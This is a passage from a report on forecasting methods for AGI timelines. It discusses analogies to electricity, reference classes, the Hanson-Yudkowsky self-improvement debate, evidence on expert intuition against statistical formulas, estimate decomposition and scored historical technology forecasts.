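*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential comparison of this kind. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and contrasts this view of AI with one in which AI resembles a separate, possibly superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI's likely scale to that of electricity and the industrial revolutions. He expects its effects to take decades because so much has to happen between an increase in AI's abilities and any change in the economy.

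One analogy compares the use of AI at work (the target) to the electrification of American factories (the source). Hesse's table can show what this analogy depends on.

| | Electricity in factories | AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Useful in almost every industry | Useful in almost every kind of office work |
| Similarity | Large gains required a new factory layout | Large gains probably require firms to reorganise |
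| Difference | Required motors, wiring and often new buildings | Runs mostly over computers and networks that firms already have |
| Difference | Could not help anyone plan the change | Can write software and help to plan the change |
| Feature to carry over | Large productivity gains after two to four decades | Unknown |

Bartha's first requirement is to explain why electricity took so long. The usual explanation is that factory owners at first put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been, and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Many owners waited to do this until their old buildings and equipment wore out. This is a causal relation of the kind Hesse wanted, so the analogy meets the requirement.

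His second requirement is harder to meet. Organisations seem slow to change for AI too. In August 2026, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited a global PwC survey in which only 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used AI agents. But part of electricity's delay came from buildings and machines that lasted for decades, and office work has no close equivalent. Unlike a dynamo, which couldn't help redesign a factory, an AI system may also be able to speed up its own adoption.

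Suppose, for illustration, that the historian's thirty years consisted of ten years waiting for old equipment to wear out, ten working out better layouts and ten retraining people. Someone who thinks AI skips the wait for equipment and halves the time needed to work out new methods would forecast fifteen years. Once the historian divides up the delay this way, his analogy becomes an argument whose parts other people can dispute.

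The analogy with electricity gives reasonable support to the claim that AI's economic benefits will lag behind its abilities, but much weaker support to any particular estimate of how many years the lag will last.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also treat these delays as something people can change. Their example is medicine, where some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are the bottleneck but ask whether drug testing could be made faster. If it could, the length of past delays is a poor guide to future ones.

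### The reference class problem

A forecaster who uses more than one past case still has to choose which group of cases to use. Suppose the would-be founder from earlier has run a business before and now wants to open a restaurant. Suppose also that 50% of new restaurants in her city last five years, compared with 70% of businesses whose founders have run one before and 30% of new businesses on her street. Her restaurant belongs to all three groups, so even if the percentages are accurate, she doesn't know which one to use.

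This is the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek writes that it arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that the problem takes different forms under different interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, although people usually think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. The founder could avoid the problem by keeping her existing degree of belief, but then she would no longer be using the base rates as a guide.

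She might combine the groups and look only at restaurants on her street with experienced founders. These are more like hers, but there may be only four, too few for a reliable percentage. If she keeps adding details, she eventually reaches a class that contains only her own restaurant, which hasn't opened yet.

Davidson's single class of ambitious technologies supported probabilities of AGI by 2036 that differed threefold, depending on how he corrected for having chosen technologies that succeeded. Other forecasters might group AGI with new species, scientific discoveries or failed predictions about AI. More data on any of these classes would make its base rate more precise, but wouldn't settle which class is right. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some idea of what makes technologies arrive early or late, and whether AGI shares those features.

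### Hanson, Yudkowsky and self-improving AI

In 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI would change the world once it became capable enough, mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias. Much of their disagreement was about which past cases were relevant.

Hanson used past changes in the rate of economic growth to forecast the effect of machine intelligence. By his rough estimates, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and nearly 70 times faster again with industry. If machine intelligence caused another jump in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. This outside view led to a startling forecast, but Hanson still expected the growth to be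 spread across many firms and people who traded with one another, as it had been before.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong reference class because AI would introduce a new mechanism. Throughout the history Hanson described, people improved their tools, knowledge and institutions, but the basic design of the human brain stayed the same. An AI that could improve its own design would get better at making the next improvement, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from modest abilities to far beyond human ones before the rest of the world could respond.

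His argument depends on whether each round of self-improvement adds more or less than the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 points. If each adds 1.1 times as much, the gain has no limit. Yudkowsky's own analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. Its chain reaction died out or grew depending on whether each fission caused, on average, slightly less or slightly more than one further fission.

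Fermi could measure that number as his team built the reactor, but in 2008 nobody could measure the equivalent for AI. Hanson also doubted that the mechanism was as new as Yudkowsky believed. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who developed computer tools in the 1960s partly so that his team could build better tools. The team invented the mouse, among other things, but never outgrew the rest of the industry. More generally, Hanson wanted people to test a new theory on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones.

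Neither argument fully meets Bartha's requirements. Hanson had a pattern from two transitions but no agreed explanation of why growth sped up, so it is hard to say whether AI would have the same effect. Yudkowsky offered a causal explanation, but nobody had observed the whole process in any past case. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that Hanson's class is complete, but it doesn't establish that improvements would multiply fast enough for one project to overtake the world.

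Researchers can now investigate part of their disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, though they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They object that most tests of progress towards it use tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly. In their own first tests, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. A forecaster would learn more about Yudkowsky's mechanism from a series of such results than from another historical comparison.

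### What people mean by "the outside view"

Forecasters sometimes treat a debate like this one as a choice between the outside view and the inside view. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they should drop both phrases. "Outside view" originally meant only forecasting from a reference class, but he noticed people using it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. He listed one well-known forecast, which uses the brain as a yardstick for the computing power AGI needs, among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views.

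Kokotajlo's main worry was that people trust these methods because of evidence that doesn't apply to them. Psychologists have good evidence that base rates improve some forecasts. That evidence doesn't support someone who adds ten years to a forecast because "the outside view" is that AI researchers are too excited, since that person chose the ten years by intuition.

He also argued that base rates would be much more useful for forecasting AGI if it had arrived many times before. He therefore thought it was exactly backwards to claim, as people commonly do, that we have to use the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive.

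Yudkowsky suggested that a forecaster is only making an analogy, not using a reference class, if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. By this rule, someone who predicts how late she will buy Christmas presents from how late she bought them in the past ten years is using a reference class, while someone who forecasts AGI from electricity, the railway and the internet is probably making an analogy.

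As one critic pointed out, even the Christmas forecast depends on this year being like earlier ones, so the difference may be a matter of degree. Measuring how much cases differ also raises the problem that Hesse and Norton identified, because only relevant differences matter. Kokotajlo offers the simplest remedy, naming the actual method. Forecasters who say "I extended a twenty-year trend" instead of "I took the outside view" let listeners know what to check.

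### Structured analogies

Psychologists usually complain that people pick poor analogies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, early research found that people tend to remember cases that look similar on the surface instead of ones with the same underlying structure, though other researchers later disputed this. The early research also found that people often fail to think of a useful case even when they know one.

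Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong developed a procedure that might help. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they asked experts to list cases similar to the one they were forecasting, rate how similar each was, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then derived a forecast from the experts' answers. In the textbook account *Forecasting by analogy*, the administrator uses a rule set in advance, so the experts can't adjust the forecast to fit a hunch.

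Forecasters predicted decisions in eight conflicts, which Green and Armstrong describe in an earlier paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004). The conflicts were real but obscure or disguised, and included a nurses' strike over pay, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between countries preparing for war. Forecasters chose from three to six possible decisions, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

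| Who made the forecasts, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Students without a method | 29% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts using structured analogies who thought of at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Working together did not improve the experts' forecasts, and general experience didn't seem to help either. Among experts who didn't use a method, those with at least five years in conflict management were right 29% of the time, against 36% for the others. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the experts were also poor at judging when their forecasts were reliable. Their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%.

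Another experiment in the 2004 paper helps explain the result. Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and estimate how many would end in each way. These students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who simply picked the most likely decision. The experts who did better had instead listed real cases whose outcomes they knew.

The 60% figure may overstate how much analogies help. Experts were not randomly assigned to have two good analogies, so those who had them may have known more about the conflict in other ways. Some conflicts were also much easier to forecast than others. Without a method, experts were right 73% of the time about the nurses and never right about the takeover. If useful analogies were easier to find for the easier conflicts, part of the advantage came from forecasting easier conflicts.

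Generalizing from these conflicts to new technologies is also a large step. There have been thousands of strikes and takeover bids, and some of the experts had worked on similar ones, but no expert has direct experience of anything very similar to AGI. The experiment gives a good reason to write down several analogies before making a forecast about AI, but it can't show that doing so will raise accuracy from 32% to 46%.

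The description of the target can also slant a list of analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to climate change, and described the target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", which brings false alarms to mind. If they had asked for cases in which scientists warned of harm from pollution, experts might have suggested leaded petrol or damage to the ozone layer. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on his blog that he found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013).

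### Placing AI on a scale of past technologies

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their impact, which lets forecasters compare AI with several technologies at once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

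Experts' forecasts can average level 8, the level of electricity, without the experts expecting AI to be like electricity. Someone who gives a 50% chance to level 7 (credit cards) and a 50% chance to level 9 (agriculture) also averages 8, while giving no chance to an impact like electricity's. The levels that forecasters considered most likely are more informative. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

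The scale compares the size of impacts, not how they come about, so a forecaster can rate AI's impact as similar to electricity's without expecting AI to spread in the same way. A forecast of level 8 by 2040 may even conflict with using electricity as a guide to speed. AI would have about eighteen years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to match electricity's effect on society, which is slightly less than the shortest delay historians found before electricity's large productivity gains in factories. It would have thirty-five years if the forecaster counted from 2005, as the historian did.

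## Experiments on when expert intuition deserves trust

A forecaster who rates AI's likely impact at level 8 instead of level 7 relies largely on her own judgement, because she can't settle the choice from a list of past technologies. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with outcomes in many other fields since the 1950s, and their results give some idea of when to trust it.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

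The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about expertise. Klein had seen intuition work remarkably well in his studies of fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which it went wrong. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains regular cues to what will happen and they have a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

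Fire commanders meet both conditions for trustworthy intuition. A burning house usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Klein and his colleagues had expected commanders to choose between two plans, but most thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. Chess masters also meet both conditions. They learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about ten years of serious play, and every game ends with a clear result.

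Experts can't always explain their intuitions. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Listeners therefore shouldn't dismiss a forecast just because the forecaster can't give reasons. But the nurses had seen many sick infants and soon learned whether they had been right.

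Experts on politics do much worse at long range. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected their forecasts for almost 20 years. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how he had them divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Kahneman and Klein say the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that long-range politics is a "zero-validity" environment, with no useful cues to learn. As an illustration, they ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

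This conclusion goes further than Tetlock's result. Even if useful cues existed, the experts would probably not have learned them from feedback that took ten years to arrive. For AGI, if nothing available today indicates when it will arrive, explicit models can't predict its arrival any better than intuition can. But if useful cues exist and nobody has had a chance to learn them intuitively, a good argument might still use them.

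Feeling certain doesn't distinguish skilled intuition from unskilled. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

### Shanteau's list of fields

Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about expertise largely because they had studied different fields. Some had studied static subjects such as physics, and others had studied subjects involving human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

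| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks and poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Test pilots, chess masters, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

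Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they were judging stayed the same while they judged it. Kahneman and Klein suspect that people in most professions are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

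AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too. A researcher who predicts whether an experiment will work may find out within days. When she predicts the date of AGI, she is also predicting what investors, governments and rival laboratories will do, so her task is more like an intelligence analyst's.

### Judgement against formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a statistical formula. The formula was more accurate in almost every study, even though the experts often had more information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula did better in 63 of these studies (46%), the experts did better in 8 (6%),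 and neither had an advantage in the other 65 (48%).

Even a very crude formula can predict better than experts do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a test at the University of Oregon, where a committee had rated applicants for graduate study in psychology. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings professors later gave the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Dawes put each applicant's test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up. This total had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings.

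The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Dawes reports the same pattern in four other comparisons, and the table lists their correlations with the true outcomes. In the last task, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on their size, shape and shade.

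| Task | People's own predictions | Formula that imitates each person | Formula with random weights | Formula with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
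| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Researchers fitted a formula to each person's own predictions so that it would imitate that person. The formula predicted better than the person in every comparison, probably because it always treated the same facts in the same way, which people don't do. Formulas with random weights did about as well on average as the fitted ones, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. People's sense of how much each factor mattered therefore seems to have added little.

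In another study that Dawes cites, doctors' knowledge of what to look for was more useful than their overall judgment. The doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas imitating experts predict better than the experts themselves. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, while formulas that imitated them were right 72% of the time. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the financial data and found that 72% of the formulas then did better than the officers they imitated. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities,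 classified 80% of the firms correctly.

These results don't show that a formula for forecasting AGI would beat an expert. As Kahneman and Klein point out, building a formula requires a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and some assurance that conditions won't change enough to make the formula obsolete. Dawes had records of many students and could find out how they had done, whereas forecasters of AGI have no such records.

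Dawes argues that equal weights can help when nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know which factors matter and in which direction. But such a formula only ranks alternatives, such as job applicants, so it can't turn computing power, investment and research talent into a predicted date. A formula may still make forecasts more consistent. A forecaster who would say 2032 on Monday and 2040 on Friday, with no new evidence, could remove that variation by writing down a rule, though the rule wouldn't correct any wrong assumptions she built into it.

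### Experiments on giving reasons

Argument-based forecasting requires people to spell out their reasons, which made predictions worse in some experiments. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999), Halberstadt and Levine had self-described basketball experts predict the eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for each prediction. The other group relied on gut feeling and avoided analysis. According to Tom Adams's *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, the group that gave reasons picked 65.2% of winners, while the other group picked 70.4%.

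The difference was statistically significant but less than half a game in every eight. The experiment also covered so few games that a couple of upsets could have mattered a lot. Both groups did worse than the betting market, whose favourites won 78.1% of the time.

Kelly (2014) reports a similar but smaller effect over 242 games. Participants who predicted only the winner made what Kelly calls "wise" predictions 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% for those who also predicted the score and 65.8% for those who also predicted other relevant details. In a set of 104 games, predicting irrelevant details made almost no difference (71.8% against 72.2%), so extra effort is unlikely to be the cause. Kelly's dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, suggests that thinking about relevant details makes them come to mind more easily, and that people then give them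 weight in the forecast. These experiments support Halberstadt and Levine's result but don't replicate it, because participants predicted details rather than listing reasons.

Reconsidering a forecast may also do harm. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown followed 150 people who forecast all 380 matches of an English Premier League season, and found that revised forecasts tended to be worse. The participants chose when to revise, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

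Sports fans are also unusually well placed to develop good intuitions, because they see hundreds of games and learn each result within hours. In *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*, Montgomery and Lee (2021) found that experts' predictions for one season of American football made nearly the best possible use of five regularities, such as the home team's advantage, while novices' predictions did not. AI researchers have had no such practice at predicting AGI, so these experiments don't show that they should trust their intuitions about when it will arrive.

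Adams describes another basketball study, by Tina Kiesler and colleagues, that helps explain why giving reasons can make predictions worse. The people who knew the most about basketball were the worst at picking winners. Their stated reasons showed that they relied too much on specific knowledge and too little on base rates, such as a team's past record. If this is the problem, teaching people to use base rates should help.

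### Training in base rates

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in four annual forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year, participants could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned new participants to training or no training. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging, statistical models, common biases and how to update a forecast.

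Each year the researchers included the 213 to 399 people who forecast often enough. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the second year, the average was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without it, on an older version of the score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. The gain is modest, but large for an hour of training. Having taken part in an earlier year did not alone significantly improve people's scores.

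The experiment provides good evidence for the training as a whole and weaker evidence for base rates in particular. In the first year, another group learned instead to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and its scores improved about as much, by 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases had the best average score. But the forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the better ones may just have made such comparisons more often.

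The questions were also about events no more than months away, many of which had some precedent. The experiment supports using base rates for a question such as whether a new AI model will come out on schedule, but it helps little in choosing a reference class for AGI.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

The modeller at the start of this report multiplied three probabilities instead of guessing one. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested a similar technique on quantities. They asked 280 people, recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper, to estimate ten numbers, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some guessed the number directly. Others estimated parts of it and multiplied them, as someone might multiply the number of drivers by the share who have an accident.

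When people estimated large numbers they were very unsure of, splitting the question into parts improved accuracy in five of six problems, though only three of the gains were statistically significant individually. Direct guesses about car accidents were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, while estimates built from parts were wrong by a factor of 1.9. Across the six problems, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of about 27 to about 8.

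Splitting an estimate into parts made it less accurate for three of the four smaller numbers. Direct guesses of yearly immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of 5, and estimates built from parts were wrong by a factor of 47. People were as unsure of the parts as of the total, so multiplying the parts made their errors worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting an estimate into parts when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are unlikely to go in the same direction. The date of AGI is hard to estimate, but the modeller may find it just as hard to say whether a given amount of computing power will be enough. Her errors may also go in the same direction. If she is too optimistic about AI and each of her three probabilities is 20% too high, their product is 73% too high (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), and her 50% should have been about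 29%.

Her forecast also differs from these problems because she is estimating the chance of an event, not the size of a number. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, argues that nobody has shown that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of this kind. It quotes a 2006 review that found only a few controlled tests of splitting forecasts into parts, mostly for extending a series of past figures. The post suggests that four people could run a useful first experiment in under six hours. Until someone tests the technique properly, the main reason to split an AGI forecast is still that others can check it.

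### What nearer milestones can teach about AGI

AI timelines fail Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition, but AI researchers get frequent feedback on nearer milestones, such as how well the next model will do on a test or whether it can finish a longer piece of work. Someone who makes such forecasts every few months could meet both conditions for those questions. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar situation among finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They think this encourages overconfidence, because people carry the confidence they gained from short-term judgements over to long-term ones.

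Skill at forecasting AI milestones would carry over to forecasting AGI only if the cues that predict next year's results kept working until AGI arrived. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to grow fivefold a year and it actually grows fourfold. After one year her estimate is only 25% too high, which she could easily put down to chance. After ten years it is more than nine times the actual figure. Yearly feedback would correct her only if she kept track of small errors that all went in the same direction.

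The milestones would also have to measure the abilities that AGI requires. If AGI depends on something that current tests leave out, such as learning from experience over several months, a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still be decades wrong about AGI. Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, if companies train their models to do well on popular tests, a forecaster who expects rapid progress will keep seeing high scores, even if the models improve much less at other work.

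She would also need to know how close a given milestone is to AGI. Her record can show that she is good at predicting when AI will complete a week-long software project, but not that AGI usually follows two years later, because nobody has ever observed that interval.

*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) gives a reason for caution about applying expert intuition to unfamiliar problems. Basketball writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN estimated the probabilities of winning single games and whole series. These estimates should be consistent with each other. For example, a team with a 60% chance in every game has about a 71% chance of winning a best-of-seven series. The experts' answers were largely consistent, but their rules of thumb could fail on a problem with the same structure in an unfamiliar setting. The experts improved with repetition, but forecasters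 can't practise on the arrival of AGI.

A forecaster can practise on longer-range questions by predicting milestones one, three and five years ahead and checking how quickly her accuracy declines with distance. Forecasting tournaments have also begun to measure this decline. A listener would have more reason to trust her date for AGI if her five-year forecasts were nearly as good as her one-year forecasts, especially if those forecasts covered years when the methods of AI research changed.

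## What past technology forecasts show about each method

A forecaster who records five-year predictions today must wait five years to grade them. To get evidence sooner, researchers have graded forecasts from decades ago, including some about technologies that didn't exist yet, most famously nuclear power.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His reason came from an experiment the year before, in which two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used much more energy than it produced.

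Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his later account, he was out walking when he saw a way round the problem. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, which have no electric charge. If some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

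Szilard showed that nuclear power was possible if a suitable element existed. Rutherford was right about protons, but he assumed that nobody would find a different process.

The argument didn't show which element would work, or whether any would. Szilard suspected beryllium and later indium, and neither worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to say there was no longer any point in maintaining it.

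That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting. Experts still doubted that a chain reaction would follow. Szilard recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he meant by calling it a "remote possibility", and Fermi answered ten per cent. Within months, teams in New York and Paris had shown that each split releases more than one neutron. Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

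Someone who fully accepted Szilard's reasoning in 1933 could not have used it to predict that a reactor would first sustain a nuclear chain reaction in 1942. His argument, like those in exploratory engineering, was about what could exist. The date depended on a discovery that Szilard had stopped expecting, and later on a war that made governments willing to fund the work.

### A failed argument and a lucky guess

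Other arguments from physics have failed. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a person would require a new metal or force. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine increases its wing area fourfold but its weight eightfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with spruce, cotton and a petrol engine. Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but it rules out larger machines only if they fly no faster than small ones. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine that flies 41% faster can carry twice the weight on each square metre.

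H. G. Wells did better on atomic energy with much less information. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and industry begins using atomic engines in 1953. Szilard had his idea for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. Wells had read about radioactivity, so he had reason to think atomic power was possible, but he offered no calculation for either date. In 1901, however, he had written that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. In 1917 German submarines came close to cutting off Britain's food supply.

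People remember Wells's date of 1933 because it matched and Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong. They rarely compile correct dismissals, such as physicists' rejections of perpetual-motion machines. If experts dismiss 1,000 proposed inventions and are right about 950 of them, a collection of famous mistakes will draw only on the other 50. Its readers will see experts who are wrong every time, although the true error rate is 5%.

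In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on a few examples chosen to fit the writer's view, prescient forecasts if the writer thinks it works and embarrassing ones if not. To learn how often a method succeeds, a researcher has to choose a set of forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then score all of them.

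### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

A few researchers have compared past technology forecasts with what happened. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, and in 2002 Richard Albright reported how the list had fared. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored forecasts from government documents and other sources. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti extracted 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller. They also describe a study of 18 scenarios about mental health care written in 1981.

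| Review | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright, innovations by 2000 | Judges decided that the forecast had come true | About 80% in computing and communications, under about 50% in other fields |
| Fye and colleagues, technology events | The event happened close to the predicted year, with a margin of 30% of the time between forecast and predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
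| Kott and Perconti, military technology by 2020 | Someone, in any country, had a system that was fully tested, on sale or in use, with partial credit allowed | 76% |
| Mental health scenarios by 2011 | The scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% (13 of 18) |

Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, and conclude that such forecasts can be quite accurate. But the two studies scored forecasts differently. For example, if a 1997 forecast said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, Fye and colleagues would allow a margin of about seven years because the forecast looks 23 years ahead. They would count it as correct only if the weapon appeared between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti would also count it as correct if the weapon appeared in 1999. They tested whether a technology would arrive by a deadline, while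 Fye and colleagues also tested when it would arrive. That difference could account for much of the gap between the two results. Szilard's case shows the same difference between predicting whether a technology will arrive and predicting when.

Kott and Perconti's figure has other weaknesses. All ten judges were senior US Army scientists, and they gave their verdicts two years before the deadline. The forecasts were often vague, so the judges had to guess what some of them meant. Kott and Perconti also rewrote hedged statements as definite ones, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". They think it's a more serious problem that they didn't count technologies the forecasters had missed, so a forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor improvements but missed the one weapon that changed warfare would score 100%.

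Forecasts about information were more accurate than those about physical things. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command systems, against 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright found a similar gap and suggested that forecasters in 1967 could rely on an established trend of computers getting cheaper and more capable. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of computing power, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict what people will manage to do with it.

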